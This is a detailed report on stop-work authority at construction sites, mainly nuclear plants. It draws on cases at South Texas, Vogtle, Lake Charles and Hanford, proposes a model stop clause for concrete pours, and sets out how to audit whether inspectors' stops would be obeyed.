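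Stopping work halfway can itself cause harm. A crane operator who stops at once may leave a load hanging over people. If fresh concrete starts to harden before the next layer goes on, the two layers may not bond, leaving a weak plane called a cold joint. The offshore rules therefore make the person in charge of the work responsible for stopping it "in an orderly and safe manner", while anyone told to stop must comply immediately. At Hanford, the employee who calls the stop must make sure the work is in a safe condition.

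A foreman could abuse wording that calls for an orderly stop by saying that the orderly way to stop a pour is to finish it. The pour plan can prevent this by listing in advance where the crew may end the pour and the steps it may take to get there.

### How to give, record and report a stop

The inspector should give the order aloud, because a crew can keep placing concrete while the inspector fills in a form. Someone else can start the paperwork afterward. Under the 2025 *Stop Work Procedure* at SLAC, a DOE accelerator laboratory in California, the worker's supervisor or the construction manager starts the form after a stop for imminent danger.

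Companies have a reason to keep the record short, since a long form encourages people to settle for an informal pause. But a log that leaves out quickly reversed stops has the same gap as the log at South Texas. The offshore section requires a written record of the decision to resume, but not of the stop itself. MCAA's *Stop Work Authority* (2019), a template for mechanical contractors, requires employers to document every stop. For most stops, one line in the day's log with the time, place, reason and outcome would be enough.

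Telling more people about a stop makes it harder to reverse quietly. At SLAC, copies of the form go to several managers, and a senior manager informs the laboratory's director and DOE's site office. But a worker may hesitate to raise a small doubt if it will reach a federal official within the hour. DOE's 2010 Hanford procedure handles this well. Any employee can stop work for a minor reason and need only tell the supervisor and the workers affected, but managers must notify DOE's representative at the facility, at any hour, if the stop involves imminent danger, serious damage or an illegal release.

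### Who may override a stop, and who restarts the work

The offshore rules give the restart decision to one person, the holder of ultimate work authority. That person may let work resume after determining that the danger "does not exist or no longer exists". These are two different decisions, since the first overrides a stop as mistaken and the second ends a stop because the danger has passed. The record should show which decision the holder made, because otherwise an auditor cannot tell a manager who corrects faults from one who dismisses them.

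A single decision-maker can act quickly and is easy to hold to account. One comment in the Federal Register proposed letting the immediate supervisor of the task decide when work resumes, but the bureau refused because the holder of ultimate work authority is responsible for safety and operations on the whole facility. The holder must also be on the facility, even a normally unmanned one, whenever a crew is working there. But someone responsible for operations also has a reason to restart them, and section 250.1930 does not require the holder to consult the person who called the stop.

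Hanford gives the person who stops work much more influence. Under the 2010 procedure, the manager and the employee must agree on what must happen before work resumes. If they can't, the stop stays in place and the decision passes to company management and a union safety representative, who must also agree. The rule was still in use under the procedure's third revision. ExchangeMonitor's *Stop Work Order Resolved at Hanford Tank Farm* reported that in March 2017 one worker stopped work over controls on beryllium, a toxic metal, and that managers lifted the order after meeting the worker the next day.

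The *Reclamation Manual* (2016) of the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs dams in the American West, called for three people to accept the precautions before work resumed: the person who stopped the work, a qualified expert and the second-line supervisor. Such arrangements keep a manager from simply dismissing a concern. They can also give one mistaken person a veto, at least temporarily, and the Hanford procedure names nobody to break a tie between management and the union.

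The MCAA template requires employers to address the concern "to the satisfaction of all involved persons" before work resumes. This can become unworkable because people may disagree about who is involved. A foreman could count only the crew, who were already satisfied, while an inspector could also count the designer, who might be unavailable.

The stop should stay in force until a decision is made, whoever makes it. The compliance-order provisions in the Energy Department's rule are a good model. The Secretary of Energy can use a compliance order to halt a contractor's work, and the contractor has 15 days to ask for a change, but asking does not suspend the order. By contrast, construction staff at South Texas kept working and then went to the inspector's supervisor.

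The person who restarts the work also needs evidence. The 2009 Hanford contract let contractors resume only after they had dealt with the unsafe condition. When DOE's own staff had called the stop, the contractor also had to tell them that the corrections were complete and wait for their spoken permission. Evidence that the original fault has been fixed may not be enough, so it should also cover the risks of the next task. In December 2017, after a stop was lifted at Hanford's Plutonium Finishing Plant, crews finished demolishing part of the plant on a Friday, according to ExchangeMonitor's *New Stop Work Order Issued at Hanford Plant Following Contamination Spread* (2017). That night small amounts of radioactive contamination turned up outside the demolition zone, probably from the demolition, and the contractor stopped work again on Sunday. The restart may still have been reasonable given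 what people knew at the time.

### How contractors break the chain of delegation

A stop-work order needs one person with the power to give it and another with a duty to obey it. On a site with several companies, the power and the duty may be set out in different documents. For example, the contractor's QA manual may authorise its inspector to stop work, while the subcontractor's contract requires the concrete crew to take instructions from its own supervisor. The foreman can then ignore the inspector without breaking any rule the subcontractor has accepted.

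Regulators have tried to close this gap. Offshore, an operator and its contractor must agree in writing on safety policies and practices before the contractor starts work, and the operator must verify that the contractor's staff have had stop-work training. Where several facilities work together, such as a mobile drilling rig attached to a fixed platform, the operator must identify one person with ultimate work authority for the whole operation. Under the Energy Department's rule, subcontractors "at any tier" count as contractors, and contractors who share a workplace must coordinate so that roles and procedures are clear.

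The simplest remedy is probably to have one procedure for everybody, as Hanford does. The Hanford Advisory Board recommended that stop-work policies be uniform for all categories of worker, including every subcontractor group. Each contract still has to include the common procedure. HMIS's *Subcontractor Safety Processes* (2024), from the company that runs Hanford's shared services, tells staff to pass safety requirements down to the lowest-tier subcontractor. Its template says that "the Subcontractor" shall take action, up to and including stopping work, on finding an unplanned hazard. Because that sentence names a company, a worker who reads nothing else may think that only the boss can decide to stop work. The template also requires the subcontractor to follow the site-wide safety programmes, which set out the worker's personal authority to stop work.

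The contract should state who pays for a mistaken stop, because the cost can undermine stop-work authority even when the documents agree. If the subcontractor must pay for the wasted concrete, its foreman has good reason to resist every stop, and the subcontractor may make a legal claim against the inspector's employer.

### A clause for a concrete pour

Suppose that a licensee's first draft, for a pour like the one in our example, reads as follows:

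> QC personnel may stop work where necessary to protect quality. QC and construction management will resolve any concerns promptly so that work can resume.

It sounds firm, but the foreman has an answer to nearly every part of it. The stop wasn't "necessary", because engineers can analyse the steel later. The subcontractor's crew doesn't answer to the contractor's QC personnel. The pour can continue while the managers "resolve" the matter, and if they disagree, the clause gives neither the last word. A corrected version might read:

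> 1. The QC inspector assigned to this pour, or the deputy named in the pour plan, may order any crew to stop work or not to start it, without anyone's permission and regardless of who employs the inspector or the crew.
> 2. The inspector must give this order if the inspector reasonably believes that the work departs from the approved drawings or procedures and that more concrete would hide the fault or make it harder to correct.
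> 3. A spoken order is enough. The foreman must obey at once, and may then take only the steps listed in the pour plan for keeping people safe and ending the pour at a planned joint. No step taken to reach a joint may cover the disputed work.
> 4. The order covers the area that the inspector names. Within 30 minutes, the foreman must enter the order's time, place and reason in the pour log and tell both the construction manager and the licensee's duty QA manager.
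> 5. The order stays in force during any disagreement. The inspector may lift it after checking the correction. Otherwise, only the licensee's duty QA manager may lift it, after hearing the inspector and examining the disputed work.
> 6. Before work resumes, whoever lifts the order must write in the log whether there was a fault and what evidence shows that the pour can safely continue.
> 7. Every contract for this pour must include this clause. The licensee pays for time and concrete lost to a stop that finds no fault.

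The site's safety procedure, under which anyone may stop dangerous work, would apply alongside it. Each addition answers an argument that somebody could otherwise start beside the trucks:

| Added wording | Dispute it settles |
|---|---|
| "or the deputy named in the pour plan" | Whether anyone can stop the pour when the inspector is elsewhere |
| "or not to start it" | Whether a power to stop work covers a pour that has not begun |
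| "whoever employs the inspector or the crew" | Whether a subcontractor's crew must obey another company's inspector |
| "must give this order" | Whether an inspector who sees a fault may let it pass to keep the peace |
| "reasonably believing" | Whether the inspector has to prove the fault first |
| "A spoken order is enough" | Whether the crew may pour until it sees a form |
| "may then take only the steps listed" | Whether finishing the wall counts as stopping safely |
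| "No step taken to reach a joint may cover the disputed work" | Whether avoiding a cold joint justifies burying the steel |
| "the area that the inspector names" | Whether crews elsewhere on the wall must stop too |
| "stays in force during any disagreement" | Whether the crew may carry on while the foreman appeals |
| "only the licensee's duty QA manager" | Whether the construction manager or the inspector's own supervisor can reverse the stop |
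| "whether there was a fault" | Whether the stop was mistaken or the crew corrected something |
| "The licensee pays" | Who bears the cost of a mistaken stop |

The rule about joints is the most debatable. It allows a stop even if that may leave a cold joint in the wall, which engineers will then have to repair. A visible defect in a known place is usually easier to deal with than hidden, misplaced steel, but a designer might reasonably choose differently for a thin or heavily loaded wall. The designer should make that choice when approving the pour plan.

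The clause also costs money before anyone uses it. For every pour, including those at night, the licensee must have a QA manager on duty who can reach the wall before the concrete in the trucks sets. A licensee unwilling to pay for that should schedule fewer night pours, because giving the decision to whichever manager is awake would probably return it to construction.

Seven paragraphs are too many to consult during an argument. The offshore rules require every job safety analysis to include the stop-work procedures. The analysis lists a job's steps and hazards, and everyone taking part must understand and sign it. A pour crew could sign a similar sheet before the trucks arrive, with the names of the inspector, the deputy and the duty QA manager at the top.

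## Why people with the authority do not use it, or are overruled

An inspector with the authority to stop a concrete pour may still let a bad one go ahead. They may worry about the schedule, fear losing their job, doubt that the fault matters, or assume that a later check will catch it. If the inspector does stop the pour, a supervisor may restart it.

Several of these causes appear together in the sworn statements from South Texas, which makes it hard to judge how much each one contributed. Two later projects help to separate them. In 2008 Shaw Group, a Louisiana contractor, announced a factory in Lake Charles to build wall and floor sections, called submodules, for reactors of a new Westinghouse design. Two of these reactors were at V.C. Summer in South Carolina, where the owners abandoned construction in 2017. Two more were at Vogtle in Georgia and began commercial operation in 2023 and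 2024. Chicago Bridge & Iron (CB&I) bought Shaw in 2013.

Much of the evidence from these projects is about reporting faults, not stopping work. Someone who reports a fault is asking somebody else to look at it, and the job may carry on in the meantime. Stopping work holds up the job immediately, and everyone on the job can see that. A person may therefore be willing to report a fault but not to stop work, so good reporting is only weak evidence that people will use stop-work authority. Poor reporting is stronger evidence that they won't, because someone who is afraid even to report a fault is unlikely to halt a job over it.

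### Schedule and cost pressure

Vector Solutions, which sells safety training, surveyed more than 600 construction supervisors and managers in the United States. According to The Safety Mag's *Safety sacrificed for deadlines on construction sites*, 45 per cent of supervisors had felt pressure to put deadlines before safety, compared with 33 per cent in a similar survey of manufacturing workers. Boeing employees who approve designs on the federal regulator's behalf have described the same kind of pressure.

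Schedule pressure is too common to explain why stop-work authority fails on some sites and holds on others. The NRC made a similar point in *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2013), a letter to CB&I about the Lake Charles plant. The agency did not believe that schedule pressure by itself leads to safety concerns, because virtually all suppliers work to aggressive schedules, including those with strong safety records.

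An episode at the plant in 2010 supports this view. Christopher Hartz was then in charge of procurement quality assurance at Shaw Nuclear Services, the sister company that was going to buy the modules. He gave his account in *Witness to the Origins of a Huge Nuclear Construction Flop*, published by the construction trade magazine ENR. Hartz felt tremendous pressure to approve the plant as a supplier, and gave it conditional approval before it had passed an audit. That June a ten-member team audited the plant and found inferior welds, untraceable filler metal, and welders stamping welds they had not made. The team voted nine to one to stop the work, although some of the largest modules were due as early as August and every member understood that a stop could put the work behind schedule.

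Hartz gave in to schedule pressure once, then resisted it the next time. By June he had three days of evidence and the support of nearly all his team, and he worked in Charlotte, North Carolina, outside the plant's chain of command. This is one man's account, and several former colleagues did not return the magazine's calls. But a report by SCANA, a part-owner of V.C. Summer, confirms that the hold on fabrication lasted until the final quarter of 2010.

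Paperwork and delays can also discourage inspectors more gradually. Hartz gives the example of a welder who makes a weld 14 inches long when the drawing calls for 12. The extra length does no harm, but the red tag had to stay on until someone wrote a nonconformance report and sent it through offices in three states. Changes like this took months. An inspector who has held up good work this way a few times has a reason to overlook the next deviation, and may misjudge whether it is harmless.

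### Fear of retaliation

In April 2013 the NRC concluded that Lake Charles had a chilled work environment, its term for a workplace where people hold back safety concerns for fear of retaliation. It based this partly on a survey that the plant's management had commissioned in February 2012. Of those who responded, 27 per cent were not confident that they could raise a quality concern without fear of retaliation, and 30 per cent knew of someone who had received a negative reaction from management after raising one. These results were worse than the industry norm. The NRC's letter does not give the number of people surveyed. A year after the survey, the company had briefed its employees on the results but had not drafted any corrective actions.

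The survey asked about raising concerns, and employees did raise them. They used the company's employee concerns programme and also went to the NRC, which received 19 allegations from the site in three years, about 35 per cent of all those it received about suppliers. The NRC found no safety issue that had gone unreported, but some employees were reluctant to take a safety issue to their immediate supervisor. This is a serious weakness for stop-work authority, because a worker can telephone the NRC in private but has to stop a job in front of everyone.

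Half of the employees the agency interviewed had seen what they took to be production staff intimidating QC inspectors. Production staff presumably pressured inspectors because an inspector who refuses to sign can hold up production. The letter does not record whether any inspector signed as a result.

Distrust also grew with rank. In the survey, 22 per cent of respondents felt their supervisor had not earned their trust, 33 per cent felt this about their department's management, and 40 per cent about senior management. A procedure that passes every disputed stop to senior managers would have sent it to the people the workforce trusted least.

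Hartz met open anger when he stopped the work. Before the audit's closing meeting, he told some local managers about the vote as a courtesy. According to Hartz, a more senior manager then threw books, smashed a chair and sent a letter opener flying past him at head height. His team refused requests to lift the order for months. This suggests that a stop can survive intimidation, at least when the person who called it works in another state and doesn't have to face the same manager the next morning, as an inspector employed at the plant would.

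Workers who are easy to replace have more to lose by speaking up. *A qualitative investigation of Hispanic construction worker perspectives* (2011) describes workers who feared losing their jobs, or getting no further work, if they complained about a ladder. One had worked for three days with an injured hand because his supervisor threatened to replace him. *Speaking up under constraints* (2026), a study of young construction workers, found that job insecurity and the expected personal harm from speaking up were often among the combinations of conditions that went with silence. But some workers with insecure jobs spoke up if they had control over their work, felt safe among their colleagues and were skilled at handling workplace politics. Neither study is about stopping work, but fear probably deters people from doing that at least as much.

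### Doubt about whether the fault matters

A reactor has several independent sets of safety cables, called divisions, so that a short circuit or fire in one leaves the others working. Each division's cables must therefore stay a set distance from those of other divisions and from ordinary cables. At Vogtle, the minimum inside a cabinet was one inch. A cable half an inch from its neighbour still works when it is installed, so an electrician or inspector could easily think the gap hardly matters.

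Bechtel was the main construction contractor for Southern Nuclear, the licensee. In late 2020, Southern Nuclear's checks found a growing number of cables too close together, and a fuller review found about 600 such faults in 22 of Unit 3's systems. The NRC's special inspection report, *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021), adds that QC inspectors had already approved 26 work packages containing such faults, some dating back to 2019.

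QC inspectors at Vogtle failed to identify the faults in the 26 packages, so they could not have stopped work over them. Better training would have helped those inspectors more than stronger authority. In other cases, according to the NRC's final decision, *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Unit 3* (2021), QC inspectors noticed faults and told craft workers to correct them. They left these faults out of the corrective action programme, the company's system for recording and fixing problems, because they considered the work to be still in progress. Power Magazine's *NRC Cites Problems at Vogtle, May Increase Project Oversight* is therefore only partly right in summarising the NRC's finding as workers knowing about the problems and not reporting them, so that work continued.

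The Vogtle inspectors weakened the stop-work authority of the managers above them by failing to record faults that were fixed on the spot. The trend stayed hidden for a long time, so managers who could have stopped electrical work across the site had less reason to do so. Getting a cable moved immediately was arguably still a good use of an inspector's authority, because it removed the fault without an argument or a months-long wait for a red tag to come off.

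The inspectors were only partly to blame, because Bechtel's QC instructions did not tell them to record faults found partway through a job, although other site procedures did. The NRC also found badly installed cable trays and supports that QC had accepted. It attributed these partly to leaders who had not emphasised that people should stop when they meet something unexpected. This is the report's most direct criticism of how individuals at Vogtle used, or failed to use, their power to stop work.

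The faults mattered, mostly because there were so many of them. The NRC rated each of its two main findings "White", meaning low to moderate safety significance, and there was no fuel in the reactor. Southern Nuclear argued that only 7 per cent of the cable installations it had checked were too close together. The NRC replied that this figure left out faults found later and all the structural ones, and that the faults affected all four safety divisions. An inspector looking at one cable could not have seen how widespread the faults were, which is a good reason to record even those that take a minute to fix.

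At Lake Charles, the NRC found that the people who knew most about nuclear safety were the most hesitant to speak. This points to fear rather than doubt as the main cause, since doubt should have affected them least. Craft workers rarely used the corrective action programme, and the NRC found that many did not understand what it was for. The two groups needed different remedies, because training in how to report a problem does little for an expert who is afraid of the consequences.

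### The belief that someone else will act

People may feel less obliged to act because others are present, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. ISHN's *The Stop Work Authority Approach*, a trade article, applies the idea to stopping work. An observer who is unsure about a hazard looks at what others are doing and, if nobody reacts, assumes things are probably all right. IRMI's *Stop Work Authority and the Bystander Effect* likewise warns that the authority may work less well in construction than its supporters hope. Both articles apply a general psychological finding to building sites without measuring it there.

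During a test of two pumps at Vogtle in late 2019, people heard a loud bang, a pipe moved visibly and the turbine building shook. ENR's *Vogtle Project Owner's Quality Assurance Gets NRC Scrutiny* quotes testimony by two monitors for the state of Georgia, Steven Roetger and William Jacobs, that nobody present wrote a condition report, the site's form for recording a problem. Two pipe supports later turned out to be damaged. The witnesses may each have expected somebody else to write the report, or they may all have thought a bang was normal for that test. The quoted testimony does not cover whether anyone halted the test.

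Vogtle also had several layers of checking, so an electrician, an inspector and a manager could each have reasonably believed that a later check would catch whatever they had missed. Bechtel's instructions had no step for checking cable separation while work was in progress, but required it at the final QC inspection. Southern Nuclear planned to walk through every room of the containment and auxiliary buildings after that inspection. According to Roetger and Jacobs, the licensee had historically tended to oversee its contractors' QA programmes rather than manage them directly.

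Late paperwork made this worse. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the project discovered a backlog of 26,000 incomplete inspection reports at the end of 2021, and that about 11,000 remained by the following May. Jacobs thought staff should have completed the reports as the work was done. An inspector who signs months later can still record a fault, but can't withhold the signature to stop work that might cover it.

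The licensee's QA department was also slow to act. In December 2020 it listed damage to safety-related equipment during the installation of ordinary equipment as its top concern, but it did not issue a formal finding until 12 March 2021, after more examples in January and February. The NRC noted that Southern Nuclear had never asked why the finding came so late in its own investigation of the matter. The cause of the delay therefore remains unknown. The delay bears more directly on stop-work authority than most of the evidence from Vogtle, because QA staff were responsible for challenging the work.

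Southern Nuclear issued a stop-work order six days after the finding. ENR's *As Vogtle's 2021 In-Service Deadline Approaches, Finish Line Slips Further Away* describes a sitewide stand-down that day. Roetger and Jacobs said this happened because the licensee had lost confidence that Bechtel and its subcontractors could meet quality standards. The licensee had the authority to stop the whole site, but used it about 16 months after inspectors began to miss the cable faults.

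Georgia Power, the plant's largest owner, pointed out in a report quoted in ENR's *NRC Cites Vogtle Safety Violations as Georgia Power Projects Construction Delays* that the violations were already in the site's corrective action programme when the special inspection began. The company deserves some credit, since its own checks had found the faults in the cable trays. But in April 2021, a month after the stop, NRC inspectors opened two cabinets and found safety cables tied to ordinary ones. The licensee then checked all 16 cabinets that control the reactor's emergency shutdown and its coolant pumps, and found faults in every one.

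### Supervisors who reverse stops

South Texas remains the best evidence that supervisors reverse stops, because the construction staff admitted it under oath. The NRC's documents on Lake Charles and Vogtle do not describe a supervisor reversing an individual inspector's stop. Such reversals may have become rare, but inspectors may also have seldom tried to stop anything, or nobody may have recorded their attempts.

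A different problem occurred at Lake Charles, where a stop ended before the people in charge had fixed its cause. Shaw Nuclear eventually lifted the 2010 order. In December 2012 Jacobs testified that Westinghouse and the plant had used the wrong type of weld on certain modules, which then needed repair at Vogtle. In 2013 Georgia Power and its partners issued their own stop-work order against the plant, according to ENR's *Nuke Project Workers Conspired to Cheat Welder Tests*. Both stops came from customers, and the plant's own inspectors, who were there every day, do not appear to have called either.

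Two cases of dishonesty suggest the difficulties an inspector there faced. In 2010 a welder took a qualification test for a colleague, and the test administrator certified the result despite knowing it was false. The administrator could have kept an unqualified welder off the job by refusing to sign. The company reported the fraud to the NRC itself and dismissed all three people. According to the NRC's *2015 Non-Licensee Actions*, workers dropped a submodule in March 2013, and CB&I officials and employees tried to cover it up. The NRC proposed a penalty of $11,200. The cover-up was a failure to report a problem rather than to stop work, but an inspector could hardly count on officials who hid a dropped submodule to uphold an expensive stop.

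V.C. Summer adds little on this question. ENR's *Nuclear Regulators Ding Firm for Subpar Safety Culture* reports that the NRC cited the plant's licensee over the anchorage and spacing of reinforcing bars. A fault like this shows an error in the design or the work, but not whether anyone tried to stop it.

### How crews decide to stop

Investigators usually arrive after something has gone wrong, so their reports describe few successful stops. Researchers have tried to fill this gap by asking workers about stopping work and by watching them do their jobs.

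For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with people in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They concluded that whether workers stop a job depends on social, technical and procedural circumstances as well as their willingness. The influences included job security, a person's credibility with others, and disagreement about the risk. Focus groups are better for learning what people worry about than how often they actually stop work.

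In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) observed repair crews at a water utility. One of them spent three months there and went out with six crews, ten operators in all, who fixed burst mains and leaking pipes. The researchers counted a stop-work decision whenever a crew considered not finishing, or decided not to finish, a job at the assigned time with its usual people.

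Stops were routine. Operators who worked alone handed all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew, and more than half of the days observed included at least one stop. Crews stopped because another crew had better equipment or more people, because their shift was about to end, or because the repair would cut off many customers at dinner time. They did not see these as safety decisions, even though a handover could bring safer equipment or spare a tired operator a long job.

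The utility's safety checklists had much less effect. Five of the six crews told the researcher that at least one item on that day's lists was impossible to meet. They carried on because any crew that took over would face the same problem. The researcher saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement. An operator found that a job was inside a rail corridor and asked for a rail observer, but he already knew the rule and never opened the checklist.

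Trust made it easier for crews to stop work. Dispatchers accepted a crew's judgement without asking for a justification, and operators knew of colleagues who had stopped because of fatigue without being punished. One operator said that "stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things". Crews were more reluctant to stop when customers had no water, when the crew had already dug a hole, or when no other crew was free.

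The study defines stopping so broadly that it includes a plumber passing a leak to a bigger crew. That plumber loses nothing and challenges nobody, whereas an inspector who stops a concrete pour halts other people's work while the concrete sets. Havinga and colleagues also suggest, based on their findings, that procedures, assertiveness training and stop-work policies may not be the best way to support a stop. Earlier research gives them some support on training. Assertiveness courses made people more willing to challenge superiors in exercises, but the wider programmes that included such courses had not improved safety. Their case against policies is weaker, because they studied a utility where people already stop freely, which can't show what a policy would do where people don't.

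People stop work more readily when there is another way to get the job done, which is the study's most useful lesson. The study recommends giving crews alternatives they can arrange themselves. For a pour, these might include a joint where the crew can safely end early, a reserved delivery slot for the next morning and an engineer who will answer the phone. Each would make stopping less disruptive, and the pour plan should already include the joint.

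*Why Formal Stop Work Schemes Do Not Work* (Greenshields, 2017), a student thesis at Lund University, finds that these schemes work differently from how companies present them. The thesis draws on six interviews, which are too few to support the sweeping claim in its title.

### Whether "anyone can stop the job" shifts blame

Some companies ask every worker to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work. Havinga and colleagues point out that such policies often oblige workers to stop unsafe work as well as allowing them to, and give the company a way to hold them accountable after an accident. For example, a manager may have set the deadline, chosen the crew and bought the scaffold. If the scaffold falls, the company can still ask the newest labourer why he didn't stop the job, even though he had the least information and the most to lose. Havinga and colleagues did not study how often companies do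 this.

A contractor writing in Construction Dive defends giving everyone the power to stop work. If only supervisors have it, the contractor argues, a company trusts a worker to operate a 50-ton excavator but not to recognise danger. This is a good argument for giving workers the power, but it doesn't answer the objection to the duty that comes with it. The contractor also warns leaders against responding to failures with blame, and a company that follows this advice removes much of the danger.

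The focus groups provide a stronger reply, because workers there found stop-work policies useful as a reason they could give for stopping. A labourer who can say that the rules require a stop doesn't have to accuse the foreman of carelessness. The wording can therefore protect workers who stop a job, even though it also exposes them to blame after an accident.

A company can keep most of this protection without the blame by giving only inspectors a duty to stop work, since finding faults is their job. Everyone else can have a right to stop dangerous work, with a written promise that the company will not discipline them for failing to use it. After an accident, investigators should also ask what consequences someone would have faced for stopping the work.

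### What the law against retaliation can do

The main protection for nuclear workers is 10 CFR 50.7, part of the federal regulations on reactor licensing. It forbids licensees, applicants and their contractors and subcontractors to punish employees for protected activities. These include telling an employer or the NRC about a possible violation, and refusing to take part in an unlawful practice after telling the employer that it is unlawful. Sections 52.5 and 70.7 apply the same rule to newer kinds of reactor licence, such as Vogtle's, and to nuclear fuel facilities.

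The section does not mention stopping work, but an inspector who halts a pour because the steel does not match the drawing is also telling the employer about a possible violation, so the law would very probably cover the inspector. Employees who suffer retaliation have 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the employer to reinstate them and pay lost wages. The NRC can fine the company or act against its licence, but it can't compensate the employee.

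Enforcement against retaliation can be slow. In May 2011 Shaw Nuclear Services fired a QA supervisor who had warned the company and its customer about possibly faulty reinforcing bars shipped to a uranium enrichment plant. The NRC proposed a $36,400 penalty in April 2013, nearly two years later, ExchangeMonitor (2014) reported. CB&I contested the violation and chose mediation, according to the Federal Register. An inspector who has at most a few hours to decide whether to stop a concrete pour may not be reassured by the prospect of a ruling two years later.

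The settlement may have done more good than the fine, because reviewing a dismissal beforehand can prevent retaliation, whereas a penalty comes after the employee has lost the job. According to the NRC, CB&I agreed to have independent managers review every proposed significant action against an employee, such as a dismissal, to set up a single employee concerns programme, and to commission independent surveys of its nuclear businesses. CB&I also declared that its workers should be free "to stop work without fear of retaliation". A second order replaced the first in September 2014, and the following May NRC staff visited Lake Charles to assess how the company was carrying it out, as recorded in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report No. 99901425/2015-201*.

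Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2015 the NRC closed a complaint by a former Lake Charles employee for insufficient evidence (NRC, 2015), and that December it could not substantiate one by a former production manager (NRC, 2015). Neither outcome proves that the company treated either complainant fairly. Section 50.7 allows employers to discipline staff for legitimate reasons, and an employer can usually offer one, such as poor performance or a shortage of work.

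Even when the law works perfectly, it protects the inspector from retaliation but does not keep the work stopped. A supervisor who tells the crew to keep pouring concrete, but treats the inspector well afterwards, has not retaliated. Overruling the inspector may still violate the company's QA programme, which the NRC can enforce, but by then the concrete will have covered the steel.

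## How to audit stop-work authority, step by step

A licensee needs to know before concrete is poured whether an inspector's order to stop would be followed, not just learn afterward who overruled the inspector. An audit can test this by checking the six conditions for real authority. The auditor can check the two conditions about written rules from documents alone, but has to interview staff, reconstruct past disputes and watch work as well to check the four that depend on people.

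### What the NRC learned from its own inspections

For years the NRC looked mainly at documents. In a 1984 staff report to Congress, *Improving Quality and the Assurance of Quality in the Design and Construction* (NUREG-1055), Altman, Ankrum and Brach judged that the agency's past QA efforts had focused on "form and paper" and neglected how companies carried out their programmes and how good the finished work was. Reviewers compared each applicant's written programme with detailed guidelines, so an approved programme was almost certain to be complete. The serious problems arose when companies put the programmes into practice. One regional administrator complained that the process had produced QA departments "short on technical expertise, long on bureaucratic paperwork".

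The report also explained why the agency had reacted slowly to bad construction. Before the agency posted resident inspectors at the sites, its staff visited only occasionally. They were slow to combine scattered findings into a picture of the whole project, and the agency wanted proof of a pervasive breakdown before taking strong action.

Altman and colleagues proposed that the NRC judge results instead of approving a description of each QA programme. The NRC would set performance objectives, companies would write their own procedures for meeting them, and inspectors would measure whether the companies had succeeded. For stop-work authority, an objective might be that a crew stops within a minute of an inspector's order.

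The staff also wanted independent firms to audit every construction project, first between 12 and 20 months after work began and then about every two years. The Marble Hill project in Indiana had shut down over construction quality only 16 months after receiving its permit. An audit of stop-work authority can begin sooner, because an auditor can rehearse a stop before any concrete is poured.

To judge whether such audits were practical, the NRC examined four that private firms carried out at plants under construction:

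| Plant | Auditor | Person-hours | Potential deficiencies | Main gaps, according to NRC staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Verde, Arizona | Torrey Pines Technology | 16,000 | 89, of which 17 valid | Too little checking of installed hardware |
| Marble Hill, Indiana | Torrey Pines Technology | 8,000 | 19, of which 2 valid | Too little review of design and management |
| South Texas | Gilbert-Commonwealth and three other firms | 4,000 | 43, of which 13 safety-related | Review limited to programme controls |
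| Midland, Michigan | TERA | 20,000 (estimate) | 10 when half finished | Too little detail on QA and project management |

The deficiency counts can't be compared because the firms used different definitions. None of the four audits covered everything the NRC staff wanted, and the staff described no test of whether an inspector could stop a crew. That omission matters most at South Texas, where construction staff had admitted under oath to ignoring inspectors' orders. The auditors there spent two weeks on the job and examined 165 welds and 3,000 feet of piping, which would not show whether crews now obeyed inspectors.

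The staff still recommended making such audits compulsory, because the audits could catch problems that the NRC's own programme missed. The commissioners sent the report to Congress but put off deciding on its recommendations.

### Check the auditor's independence first

Congress had defined an independent inspector as one with no responsibility for a plant's design or construction. That is a sensible minimum, but each utility in the trial chose its own auditor. A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its report, even if it had no part in designing or building the plant.

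Before starting, the auditor should find out who chose the audit firm, who can end its contract, who picks the people it will interview and who may edit its report. A good contract lets the auditor draw the samples and send the full report to the licensee's board and the site's managers at the same time. Afterwards, anyone who doubts the result can compare the draft with the final version and ask for a technical reason for each change.

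An internal auditor who reports to the chief executive may still not be independent, because they may hope to work for the construction manager next year. An outsider without that conflict of interest may know too little about concrete to recognise a foreman's bad excuse. Pairing an outside lead auditor with an engineer from another site would help with both problems.

The auditor should be cautious about requiring the same separation for inspectors. Florida Power & Light, which built its St. Lucie 2 reactor in about half the usual time, made QC part of its construction organisation and had QA staff check the inspectors' work. Altman and colleagues found that a rift remained between QA and QC, but construction workers did not see the inspectors as the enemy. This arrangement looks worse on an organisation chart than the one at South Texas, where inspectors reported separately from production.

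### Trace the power from policy to the pour

The auditor can start with one inspector who will be on duty tomorrow and work backwards through the documents. The auditor first reads the sheet the inspector carries to the pour, then the pour procedure, the contractor's QA manual, and the programme that the NRC accepted. The auditor also reads the crew's subcontract, because it may be the only document that binds the foreman.

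At each level, the auditor notes who may stop work, on what grounds, who must obey, who may lift the stop and whether it stays in force during a disagreement. Starting from a real person and reading up to the policy exposes mismatches that are easy to miss when reading down. For example, the policy may give the power to "QA personnel", while the inspector at the wall is a subcontractor's "QC technician". Or the policy may use the word "stop" where the pour procedure uses "recommend".

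The best evidence is a current document at the place of work that gives this inspector the power to stop work, and a contract clause that obliges this crew to obey. The auditor should also check revision dates. If the company rewrote all its procedures a week before the audit, they will be consistent, but few people on site will have read them.

Inspectors may have the power to stop work in practice even if the documents don't grant it, since crews on a well-run site may have obeyed them for years without a written clause. The gap still needs closing, because a new foreman or subcontractor may not share the habit. It is more dangerous to assume that written authority works in practice, as the NRC did at South Texas when it closed the stop-work item largely because of new procedures.

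### Interview holders and the people they would stop

An auditor learns more by describing a situation to an inspector than by asking "Do you have stop-work authority?", because anyone can guess the right answer to that question. For example, the concrete trucks have arrived, three reinforcing bars are out of position and the foreman wants to pour. The auditor can ask what the inspector would do, what would happen if the foreman refused to stop, and who could let the pour go ahead. An inspector who would phone a supervisor for approval before stopping the pour does not have stop-work authority in practice, even if the policy grants it.

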